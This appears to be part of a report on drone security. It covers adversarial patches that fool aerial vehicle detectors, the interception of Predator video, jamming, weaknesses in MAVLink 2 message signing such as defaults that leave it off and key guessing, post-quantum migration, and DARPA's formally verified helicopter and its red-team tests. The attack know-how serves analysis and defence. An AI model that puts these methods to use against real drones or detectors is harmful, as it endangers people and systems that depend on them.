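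The 5,783 frames with patterns are also weaker evidence than they seem, because at 25 frames per second they amount to less than four minutes of video of three cars. The team did not film the cars under random patterns for comparison. In its digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, while the optimised patterns cut them by 71 and 88 per cent. Some of the drop outdoors therefore probably came from just covering the roof.

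### Later tests and newer detectors

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so these scores are a poor guide to current detectors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also used YOLOv3 but reported a more familiar measure, mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. The optimised roof pattern cut it from 56 per cent to 6 per cent, but a random pattern cut it to 20 per cent. Their outdoor figures are the ones Du and colleagues had published, so the two papers provide only one outdoor test between them.

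*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested four detectors, including the newer YOLOv8n, on simulated aerial pictures. Optimised decals hid the vehicle in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, and unoptimised decals of the same size hid it in 1 to 5 per cent. The difference was at most 2.6 percentage points for any one detector. This is a serious problem for any study that reports an attack's success without such a comparison.

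Shrestha and colleagues limited the decals to colours that a real printer could produce and required each one to look plausible and work on every vehicle. To measure how much the last requirement weakened the decals, they used a segmenter, a network that labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. A printable decal fitted to a single picture made the segmenter miss 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the decal covered, compared with 3 per cent for one that had to work on all vehicles.

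Segmenters were often easier to fool than detectors, though some resisted almost completely. With the camera nearly overhead, the attack on one segmenter succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. From higher up, each pixel covers more ground, so the fine detail of the pattern blurs.

The team also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to flying heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.133. The rate predicted in simulation was lower, at 0.121, so the test was too small to show that printing weakens the attack.

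### Do the patterns work in the field?

The best evidence that printed patterns don't mislead a drone's image recognition comes from a test on a desert property in California. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put patterns on a Jeep and along its route, and recorded 22 videos from a drone following it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

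They then looked for the cause. The same kind of pattern worked when they pasted it digitally into the desert pictures, and the printed sheets produced false detections in close-up phone photographs. They mainly suspected scale. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect.

But these patterns were poorly prepared for physical use. The team had made all but one of them without varying the size or angle. One set was made from satellite pictures in which the pattern would have covered a square 48 metres wide, but the print was 1.2 metres wide. Du and colleagues had optimised theirs on photographs of the actual street and car park, at roughly the right scale. The two results are therefore compatible. A pattern can work if it is made for a known place, height and detector, but it probably won't work in unfamiliar conditions.

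Researchers who design attacks acknowledge that scale is a problem. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) studied digital attacks on pictures of military and civilian vehicles one to five kilometres away, and list scale as a possible weak point, along with object type, orientation and position. In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say it is a fundamental limitation of current attacks that they don't work consistently across scales, and propose a pattern meant to overcome it.

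The objection is much weaker at close range. Researchers used a patterned umbrella against consumer drones that follow a person by camera. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that the attack could draw three commercial models close enough to catch with a net gun, or make them crash. The researchers warned the manufacturers. Military drones also come close to the ground when they land or attack. If the altitude figures from the simulation hold in real flight, a drone might recognise a truck from 60 metres but fail to recognise it as it descends.

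This evidence does not show how often such patterns would defeat a military system. According to *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the battlefield risk remained largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set out a 24-month programme in which a red team would attack autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. Its results would be more useful for judging that risk than another digital benchmark.

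### Training and masking

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of defences, covering 11 defences, 11 detectors and 94 patterns. The test images show people at ground level, so the defences may rank differently for vehicles seen from the air. The table gives average precision for a selection of the results, where 100 is perfect.

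| Defence | Average precision under attack | Lowest result | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 5 | none |
| Ad-YOLO | 63 | 27 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 61 | 21 | 0.04 s |
| NutNet | 77 | 56 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76 | 41 | 32 s |

Ad-YOLO uses adversarial training, in which engineers add attack patterns to the training pictures so that the network learns to handle them. Most of the extra work happens before the flight. Ideally, engineers would make a new pattern against the current version of the network at every training step, but *IPG* (2025) calls this impractical for object detection because a pattern can appear in so many positions. The training also protects mainly against the patterns it includes. Against a T-shirt design outside its training set, Ad-YOLO's average precision was only 8. Retraining it on the larger collection from Zheng and colleagues, which also lacked that design,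 raised this to 38.

SAC, NutNet and PAD look for a suspicious region and remove it before the detector runs. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about a metre while NutNet processes one picture and about 480 metres while PAD does, and a small drone's computer may well be slower than the one in the benchmark. PAD also did worse on photographs of printed patterns than its digital score suggested, because it sometimes mistook people for patterns and masked them, so the detector missed them as the attacker intended.

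An attacker who knows which defence a drone carries can design a pattern to evade it. SAC was easy to bypass this way, while PAD held up fairly well. Patterns that resemble ordinary images also got past most of the defences, though they were weaker attacks to begin with. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) proposes a defence specifically for drones that does not depend on a particular detector, which would make it easier to add to an existing aircraft.

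### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends one type, which works by covering parts of the picture. The software masks one area, runs the network to get a label, then moves the mask and repeats until it has covered every place where a pattern of a given size could be, so at least one run hides the pattern completely. In the simplest version, the software accepts a label only if every run gives the same one, and otherwise raises a warning. As long as the network labels the picture correctly when the pattern is hidden, an attacker cannot get a wrong label accepted.

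That condition often fails. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier methods could not certify pictures that the network mislabels anyway, or whose masked versions get different labels, and they extend the proof to some of these. Each mask also requires another run of the network. *CertMask* (2025) reduces this work with a more efficient set of masks. It leaves video and patterns of unknown size to future research, although a drone has to deal with both.

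For now, defences certified by proof are also less accurate. With one pattern in the scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 69 for each of two certified defences, against 87 for NutNet and 32 with no defence. The computing time of one of the certified defences also rises exponentially with the number of patterns.

### A second sensor or a person

A printed sheet changes a truck's colours but does not remove its engine heat, so a thermal camera may still find it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists colour and thermal cameras on the programme's test drone. For the ground vehicle, it lists colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor.

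The benefit of pairing a colour camera with a second camera depends on how the drone combines their results. Suppose each camera finds 90 per cent of trucks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If both must detect a truck, the drone finds 81 per cent of trucks and false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent, but a pattern that blinds the colour camera hides every truck. If a detection from either camera is enough, the drone still finds 90 per cent of trucks during that attack, but false alarms in normal use rise to almost 10 per cent, and a decoy has to fool only one camera. For an armed drone, requiring both cameras to agree before an attack is safer, because missing a truck is usually better than striking the wrong vehicle. A drone checking its landing area for people should respond to a detection from either camera.

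Human confirmation works on the same principle, with a person as the second sensor, and it needs a working link at the moment of decision. The war in Ukraine has tested it informally. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks*, for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that Russian forces were painting vehicles in bold stripes to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, who led the White Sands spoofing test, told the broadcaster that the stripes make a truck unlike the pictures the software learned from, but that any one paint job would not work for long. Ukraine can photograph striped trucks and retrain the software. Stripes that confuse the software can also be conspicuous to a human operator. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, a report in a Croatian newspaper, noted that many people doubt the tactic because operators still take part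 in the key decisions.

That reasoning holds for an operator who watches the whole video. An operator who reviews only what the software has flagged will reject a decoy but will never see a truck that the software missed. Some newer patterns are also designed to fool people. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its patterned clothing lowered detection by people as well as by several networks, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that imitates its surroundings to be less noticeable to an observer.

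## The intercepted Predator video and the protection of radio links

An operator can correct a drone's image recognition only while its video is arriving, but other people may be able to watch the same video. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that insurgents in Iraq had used software that cost $25.95 to record unencrypted video from US Predator drones.

### What the insurgents could see

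American forces found the first recordings in December 2008 on the laptop of a captured Shiite militant and more in July 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Such video can show insurgents which roads and houses a drone is watching, and so when to hide or move. Officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone, and *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (Mark, 2009) reports that they also had no proof of altered flights or disrupted missions. The officials had an interest in saying this, but their account is plausible because receiving a broadcast does not give anyone the means to send valid commands.

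Press reports disagreed about whether the insurgents picked up the video directly from the aircraft or from a satellite that relayed it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the argument that a weak, direct signal would have been safe. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) he pointed out that a good antenna makes up for low power, and that a drone at 1,500 metres is visible over flat ground from almost 140 kilometres away:

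distance to the horizon = √(2 × Earth's radius × height) = √(2 × 6,371 km × 1.5 km) ≈ 138 km

Bellovin, an outsider, guessed that the Predator had no video encryption because equipment that could do it was uncommon in the mid-1990s and might have added considerable weight and cost. The Journal's sources, quoted in Boing Boing's *Hacking the Predator drone* (2009), gave reasons that fit this account. They said that some of the Predator's communications technology was proprietary and didn't work easily with common encryption systems. A fix would have caused delays and raised the price, and some officials feared that it would slow the sharing of urgent video with allies. MPR News' *About those drones* (2009) reports that the government had known about the flaw since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s, but that the Pentagon assumed local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it.

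Encryption would have made the video hard to share, because a Predator broadcast it to many receivers and each would have needed a key. If they all held the same key, an enemy who captured one receiver could decrypt every feed. Separate or frequently changed keys limit that damage, but soldiers then have to load the right key in the field, and a unit with the wrong one cannot see the video. Bellovin thought the designers might have had to weigh lives lost to interception against lives lost to mistakes with keys.

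Encrypting the video took years. A Pentagon official announced in December 2009 that the military had already dealt with the problem, but AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) noted that encrypting a decade-old system meant upgrading several components between the drone and ground control. Wired reported in October 2012 that more than half of the Predators and newer Reapers still lacked fully encrypted video, and that the work would probably last until 2014.

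Much cheaper aircraft now have the same weakness. Many small attack drones in Ukraine send unencrypted analogue video because the equipment is light and cheap and the picture arrives with almost no delay. Soldiers on both sides carry receivers that show them an approaching drone's video.

### Secrecy, origin, replay and jamming

According to the Journal, members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the Predator's unencrypted video link in 2004 and 2005, mainly because they worried that Russia or China might alter the video before it reached commanders. Encryption would have hidden the video from the insurgents, but preventing alteration also requires proof of where the video came from, which encryption alone does not provide.

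Many ciphers combine a message, bit by bit, with a stream of secret bits. If someone flips one bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in the decrypted one. An attacker who knows where a command stores the altitude can therefore change it without reading it. The receiver needs a tag computed with a secret key to detect the change, like the one on Galileo's navigation data.

In a replay attack, an enemy could record a genuine command to land and transmit it again the next day, still correctly encrypted and tagged. The tag must therefore also cover a counter or timestamp, so that the receiver can recognise an old message. None of these measures prevents jamming, because jamming stops the message from arriving.

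| Protection | What it prevents | Usual method | In MAVLink 2 signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | An outsider reads the message | Encryption | No |
| Proof of origin | An outsider forges or alters a message | Tag computed with a secret key | Yes |
| Replay protection | An outsider reuses a genuine message | Counter or timestamp covered by the tag | Yes, with a gap after some restarts |
| Resistance to jamming | Noise drowns the message | Frequency hopping, directional antennas, cable | No |

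### Keeping the link under jamming

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels together, in an order that outsiders should not be able to predict. Suppose a link uses 50 channels and a jammer blocks ten of them. A command sent once has a one-in-five chance of being lost. If the radio sends it three times on randomly chosen channels, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The jammer can cover all 50 channels instead, but then it can put only a fiftieth of its power into each.

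Sharifi and colleagues rate frequency hopping as highly suitable for small drones because it adds little hardware or computing. It works less well against a jammer that listens for each transmission and reacts. It is hard to say how much less, because they found that studies differ too widely in their jammers and measurements for a fair comparison.

Distance usually favours the jammer, because an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 20², or 400, times stronger at the drone. If the drone has a directional antenna that boosts the operator's signal 100 times more than the jammer's, the jammer's signal is still four times stronger. If the link also hops over 50 channels,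 a jammer that covers them all splits its power among them. Its signal on each channel is then only 0.08 times as strong as the operator's, and the link should work.

A directional antenna is easy to fit at the ground station, where it strengthens the command signal and helps pick up faint video. Fitting one to the drone is much harder. Sharifi and colleagues judge that the antenna arrays and extra radio electronics are too large and heavy for small multicopters and use too much power, though bigger drones already carry such arrays to protect satellite navigation.

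A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link. As the drone flies, it unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool, and the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator as pulses of light. A radio jammer cannot affect the fibre, and an enemy cannot find the drone by listening for its transmissions. Russian units began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

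The cable also has drawbacks. A ten-kilometre spool weighs a kilogram or more, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and the drone can fly only as far as the fibre reaches. Trees and buildings can snag the cable. Both armies have responded to these drones with physical defences, such as nets over supply roads. Both also accept a heavier, clumsier aircraft, which suggests that jamming was stopping many of their radio-controlled ones.

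Firm numbers for jamming alone are scarce. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. That figure includes failures from technical faults and pilot error as well as jamming.

When the link fails anyway, the drone follows a preset rule after a delay chosen by the unit. At 15 metres per second, a ten-second delay means 150 metres of unsupervised flight, while a one-second delay could send the drone home every time it passes behind a building. A reconnaissance drone can climb or retrace its route until it regains the signal. An attack drone often loses the link in the last few hundred metres, as it drops behind trees and nears the jammer, and turning back there wastes the flight.

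Ukrainian developers have therefore added software that locks on to a target in the camera image and completes the approach without the operator. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the gain depends on the operator choosing the right target before the link fails. Once the link has failed, nobody can correct the software if it drifts to another object.

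### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

Many small drones and their ground stations communicate in MAVLink, an open message format. Its second version can attach a signature to each message. The term is slightly misleading because the drone and the ground station share the same 32-byte secret key, whereas a digital signature normally uses a private key that only the signer has.

The specification, MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, adds 13 bytes to each signed message. One byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp and six hold the signature. To compute the signature, the sender joins the key, the message, the link number and the timestamp, and puts them through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits which are practically impossible to predict without knowing the whole input. The sender keeps the first 48 bits:

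signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

The drone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. Shortening the hash saves 26 bytes per message and closes a known weakness. Someone who has the full SHA-256 result for a key followed by a message can compute a valid result for a longer message without knowing the key. They cannot do this when 208 of the 256 bits are missing.

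The timestamp counts ten-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and has to increase with every message. The drone stores the latest timestamp for each sender and link and rejects any message with an older one. It keeps a separate record for each link because a message sent by a slow radio may arrive after a newer one sent over Wi-Fi. The drone also rejects any message whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its own clock. A message it has not yet received can still arrive up to a minute late, which allows for slow radios but also helps someone who delays messages on purpose.

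Like Galileo's authentication, this check covers every message and needs no server. But it does not enforce least privilege by itself, because anyone who holds the key can sign any command. *MAVLink2 Signing*, from ArduPilot, one of the two main open-source flight-control projects, warns that signing does not encrypt the data. An eavesdropper can still read the drone's position and orders, much as the insurgents could watch the Predator video.

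### Keys, clocks and default settings

Six bytes can be long enough for a signature because an attacker has to send each guess to the drone to find out whether it works. There are 2⁴⁸ possible signatures, about 281 trillion. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 8,900 years. During a one-hour flight, the attacker's chance of forging a single message is about one in 78 million.

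An attacker can guess the key far more quickly if a person chose it. The specification allows a ground station to make the key by hashing a typed password, and an attacker who has recorded a few signed messages can test passwords against them without contacting the drone. Eight lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations, which a computer testing a billion a second would exhaust in three and a half minutes. A randomly generated 32-byte key has too many possible values for any such search to succeed. As a further precaution, the specification calls for developers to strip signatures from flight logs, because people often post the logs online.

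The operator also has to load the key onto the drone safely. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that its ground software sends the key to the vehicle in plain text, so the operator should send it over a secure connection. PX4, the other main open-source project, accepts a new key only through the USB port. It then stores the key on a removable memory card, and removing the card disables signing. A later case covers what an enemy can do with the keys in a captured drone.

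PX4 also saves its timestamp too rarely. The specification recommends saving it at least once a minute, so that a restarted drone can still reject old messages. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the software saves it only when someone sets the key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people pull out the battery instead. A drone without its own clock can therefore restart with the time at which it received its key, perhaps months earlier. Under the specification's rules, it could then accept messages recorded since that date, until a newer signed message or GPS time moves its clock forward.

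The most common weakness is probably that operators have not turned signing on. It is off by default in PX4, and changing the setting has no effect until the drone has a key. In March 2026 a public vulnerability record listed this default as a critical flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) explains that without signing, anyone who can reach the MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the flight controller. The official entry, MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), lists only a simulator version as affected, but PX4's documentation describes the same default for real vehicles.

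There are practical reasons for leaving signing off. Equipment that does not support it has to discard signed messages, so an old radio tool or ground station can stop working. A mix-up over keys can also leave an operator unable to command the drone. If a lost drone's key has become corrupted, the specification still allows the ground station to show the position the drone reports, preferably marked as untrusted. Even with signing fully on, PX4 accepts three types of unsigned message, which carry radio status, nearby air traffic and collision warnings, because the devices that send them may not support signing. A forged traffic warning could therefore still get through.

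### Encryption that has to last for decades

Bellovin wrote that by 2009 the ability to intercept the Predator's video had become commonplace, and that "the ability to upgrade quickly is gone". A military that uses good encryption can face the same problem if the mathematics behind it fails while the aircraft is still in service.

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use today. These methods let two parties agree on a secret key over an open channel, or let a device check a digital signature without holding the signer's secret. Post-quantum algorithms do the same jobs with different mathematics. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST plans to replace the vulnerable methods for signatures and key agreement.

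MAVLink's message signatures are fairly safe from quantum computers because they rely on a shared key and a hash. The best known quantum search would reduce a random 256-bit key to the strength of about 128 bits, which is still far too much to search. Public-key methods matter more when a unit sends new keys to drones by radio, or when a drone checks that a software update is genuine. Post-quantum signatures are large. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, lists one standard type at 4,627 bytes, compared with six for MAVLink's current signature. A MAVLink 2 message carries at most 255 bytes of content, so the larger signature would need 19 messages, which is reasonable for a software update but not for every steering command.

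In June 2026 the Pentagon published its first department-wide plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography. High-impact systems must support quantum-resistant methods by 31 December 2030 and the whole force by 31 December 2031, according to Quantum Computing Report. The plan covers weapons platforms as well as networks, according to GovCIO Media's *War Department Details Post-Quantum Cryptography Roadmap*. Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, writes in the foreword to its *DoW PQC Strategy* that she expects the move to affect nearly every deployed military asset in some way.

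Replacing the hardware in all of them within five years would be very difficult. *DOW Seeks Input on Software-Based Post-Quantum Encryption* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon asked industry for post-quantum encryption it could install without changing radios or cryptographic cards. The request does not show that such a product exists for every radio, and an old processor may lack the memory or speed for the new algorithms.

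New findings have since made the timetable look riskier. At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical, but the panel expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

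In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice results, and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have not published the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular drone's link is affected. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Updating aircraft spread across several continents is far harder for an armed force than updating servers is for a company.

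The US National Security Agency had already told the owners and suppliers of military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can store until they are able to decrypt them. An old steering command will be worthless by then, but surveillance video may still reveal what a unit was looking for and how it operated.

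The cryptographers' panel recommended designs in which engineers can replace one algorithm quickly without rebuilding the rest. A drone designed this way needs spare memory and computing power, messages that identify the algorithm they use, and a way to check that replacement software is genuine. If that check relies on an old signature method, an attacker who breaks it can install fake software, so the check should be among the first things to change.

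During the changeover, drones and ground stations have to support both algorithms, and an attacker may try to make them fall back on the weaker one. The operator therefore needs a way to switch off the old algorithm. In MAVLink, a signed message carries a flag, and a receiver must discard any message with a flag it doesn't recognise. Developers could mark a new kind of signature with another flag, but every drone, radio tool and ground station in a unit would need new software before the operator could safely disable the old kind.

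## DARPA's mathematically verified helicopter software

An attacker who breaks into a drone's camera software may be able to read the signing keys from the mission computer's memory and sign their own commands. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to rule this out with mathematical proofs. Its engineers rebuilt the software for a small quadcopter and then for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

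The developers used formal methods, which means analysing software, or a model of it, to prove that it meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which tries a sample of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them. But it covers only the properties in the specification, and it holds only as long as its assumptions are true.

A red team attacked both aircraft before the engineers changed anything. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that the testers easily broke into the quadcopter and compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

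Memory faults are common in C and C++, the usual languages for this kind of software. Both let a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside for a message. The excess overwrites whatever comes next, and an attacker who controls the message can use this to run their own instructions. The original Little Bird had no barriers between the parts of its mission software, so a fault in the camera code could expose the navigation functions too.

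### How the four parts fit together

The team, led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins, started with a model of the whole system. It lists every program aboard, the data each one sends and receives, and the processor it runs on. Each component has a contract stating its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE checks whether the guarantees together imply a property of the whole aircraft. If they don't, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

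On the Little Bird, the team used AGREE to check the rules for ground stations. The helicopter follows a NATO standard under which a station needs level 3 authority to control the camera and level 4 to steer the aircraft. An authentication component passes on only messages that decrypt and authenticate. A permissions manager then passes on navigation commands only from a station with level 4, and an input component sends the flight computer only what the manager lets through. Together, these guarantees imply that a station with only level 3 authority cannot steer the helicopter.

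The helicopter therefore applies least privilege without contacting a policy server. But it relies on permissions that its operators set at the start of the mission, so it cannot detect that an enemy has since captured a ground station. AGREE also assumes that each component meets its contract. Engineers have to show separately that the code does so, and Cofer and colleagues accept either proof or thorough testing.

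The company Galois developed Ivory, a programming language for the components that rules out writing past the end of an array and similar memory faults. Ivory keeps array positions in range by wrapping them around. In an array with entries 0 to 9, a request for entry 12 returns entry 2. An attacker can't use the mistake to reach other memory, but the program still uses the wrong entry. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, warns that such errors can be subtle and hard to find.

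The programs on the mission computer run on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program can do with memory and devices. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions, which made seL4 small enough for its developers to prove its code correct. The kernel divides the computer into partitions. A program can use a piece of memory or contact another program only if it has a capability, a permission that the kernel stores and the program cannot forge.

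On the quadcopter, the camera software ran on Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. The software could pass only boxes marking the objects it had detected to the rest of the mission computer.

Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generates seL4's configuration and the connecting code directly from the model. An engineer who did this by hand might add a connection that the model lacks, and the proofs about the model would no longer apply to the aircraft. The team did not verify most of Trusted Build, but it did prove that the code that carries messages between seL4 components is correct.

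### What the isolation proof guarantees

The proof of seL4 shows that its C code behaves as its specification requires, whatever the programs running on it do. Further proofs show that, under this specification, a program cannot change data, read data or interfere with another program's resources without authorisation. If the camera's partition has no capability for the memory that holds the keys, the camera software cannot read or change them.

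The guarantee depends on how engineers set up the partitions. If they let the camera send messages to the flight controls, seL4 will also deliver messages from an attacker who has taken over the camera. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also cautions that the proved properties may not cover all the behaviour users expect.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply. The proofs don't cover about 340 lines of low-level ARM code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, so that code has to be correct. The hardware also has to work as expected and be free of tampering. An enemy who has captured a drone can tamper with its hardware.

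Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are a more common problem. A faulty driver, the program that operates such a device, could make the device overwrite the kernel, so the driver needs its own proof. The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

The proofs apply only to particular versions of seL4 on particular processors, which weakens the claims about the helicopter. An older edition of the seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* lists only one version, for ARM, as having the full set of proofs. The Little Bird's mission computer had an Intel processor. In September 2017, seven months after the final flight, Rockwell Collins reported that the proof for Intel's 64-bit design still had gaps.

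Until recently, the security proofs did not cover virtual processors, which virtual machines need. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe them as new to those proofs. Both HACMS aircraft kept their old camera software in virtual machines, so the proofs of the time did not support DARPA's statement that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. The partition did hold in the tests, which is good evidence, though not mathematical proof.

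### Refitting the helicopter in three phases

The Little Bird's original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. In 2009, seL4's developers reported that proving 8,700 lines of C correct had taken about 20 person-years, including the time to build their tools. At that rate, the helicopter's mission software alone would have taken about 200 person-years. The team therefore rewrote the most critical parts and isolated much of the rest. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme at DARPA, compares this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and calls it a "cyber-retrofit" in *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

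In the first phase, the engineers put seL4 underneath the existing system, so Linux and all the mission software ran in one isolated partition. They had to replace the processor board because the old one lacked the hardware support seL4 needed. This phase did little to protect one part of the mission software from another, since the camera and flight functions still shared a partition.

In the second phase, the engineers separated them. They rewrote the flight functions in Ivory and added the authentication component and the permissions manager. The camera control and the data recorder kept most of their old code, and each ran in its own Linux partition. The engineers did not change the ground station's software, but put a small authentication program between it and the radio. In a flight on 24 July 2015, the helicopter still flew as expected.

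The third phase dealt with the helicopter's flight computer. Its original 20,000 lines of C had grown to about 40,000 when Boeing moved them to VxWorks, a commercial operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. The team rewrote the code for following waypoints and handling input and output. They kept VxWorks and the old C code for the innermost control loop, although nobody had formally verified either, because seL4 did not support the flight computer's PowerPC processor.

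Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. That is a good argument about radio commands, but the flight computer also read the GPS and inertial navigation system directly, so false satellite signals like those at White Sands could have reached it without passing through seL4.

The final version also had a geo-fence, a rectangle the helicopter was not supposed to leave. The software rejected any uploaded route that crossed the boundary. In flight, it checked position and speed and made the helicopter circle inside the fence if it was about to leave.

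### The red team's tests

The red team had favourable conditions. According to Fisher, the testers had the source code and documentation, took part in design meetings, and reassessed the aircraft after each of the three 18-month phases. Later they could also run their own code with full administrator rights in one of the old Linux partitions. This tested isolation directly, because they did not first have to break into the camera software. DARPA reports that they had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter.

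They found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In their final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, they concluded that the vehicles could withstand most kinds of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". This is strong evidence, but it applies only to the upgraded parts, and the public accounts come mainly from the people who built the software or paid for it.

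The Little Bird then underwent two planned attacks in flight during a demonstration on 9 February 2017. A rogue maintenance device, plugged into the data recorder's USB socket, introduced a virus that repeatedly sent the camera a command to fold away. The attack worked on the original software, which did not separate the data recorder from the camera. On the rebuilt helicopter, seL4 confined the virus to the data recorder's partition.

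The other attack simulated camera software that a supplier had corrupted. Boeing altered the camera code to report that the camera was aimed at a mountain just outside the geo-fence, and the operator switched the helicopter to a mode in which it circles whatever the camera is pointed at. The geo-fence made the helicopter circle inside the boundary instead. Isolation could not have stopped this attack, because the camera software sent a correctly formatted message over a connection that the design allowed it to use. The flight is therefore stronger evidence for the geo-fence, a fairly simple rule about position, than for seL4.

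DARPA writes that the team was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots, but the engineers at Rockwell Collins note that a safety pilot could override the automatic system. One rewritten function, which detects whether the helicopter is on the ground, was tested in a simulator rather than in flight. The team judged an attack on that function near the ground too dangerous even with a safety pilot.

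The April 2017 quadcopter demonstration showed the effect of isolation more directly. In both flights, attackers used an unprotected Wi-Fi link to enter the camera's Linux system, which ran in a virtual machine. On a version of the software with a known weakness, they escaped the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the aircraft in "hostile" territory. On the verified version, they could see only blank memory. They then overloaded Linux until it crashed, which also stopped the camera software. The operator kept control of the aircraft and restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds.

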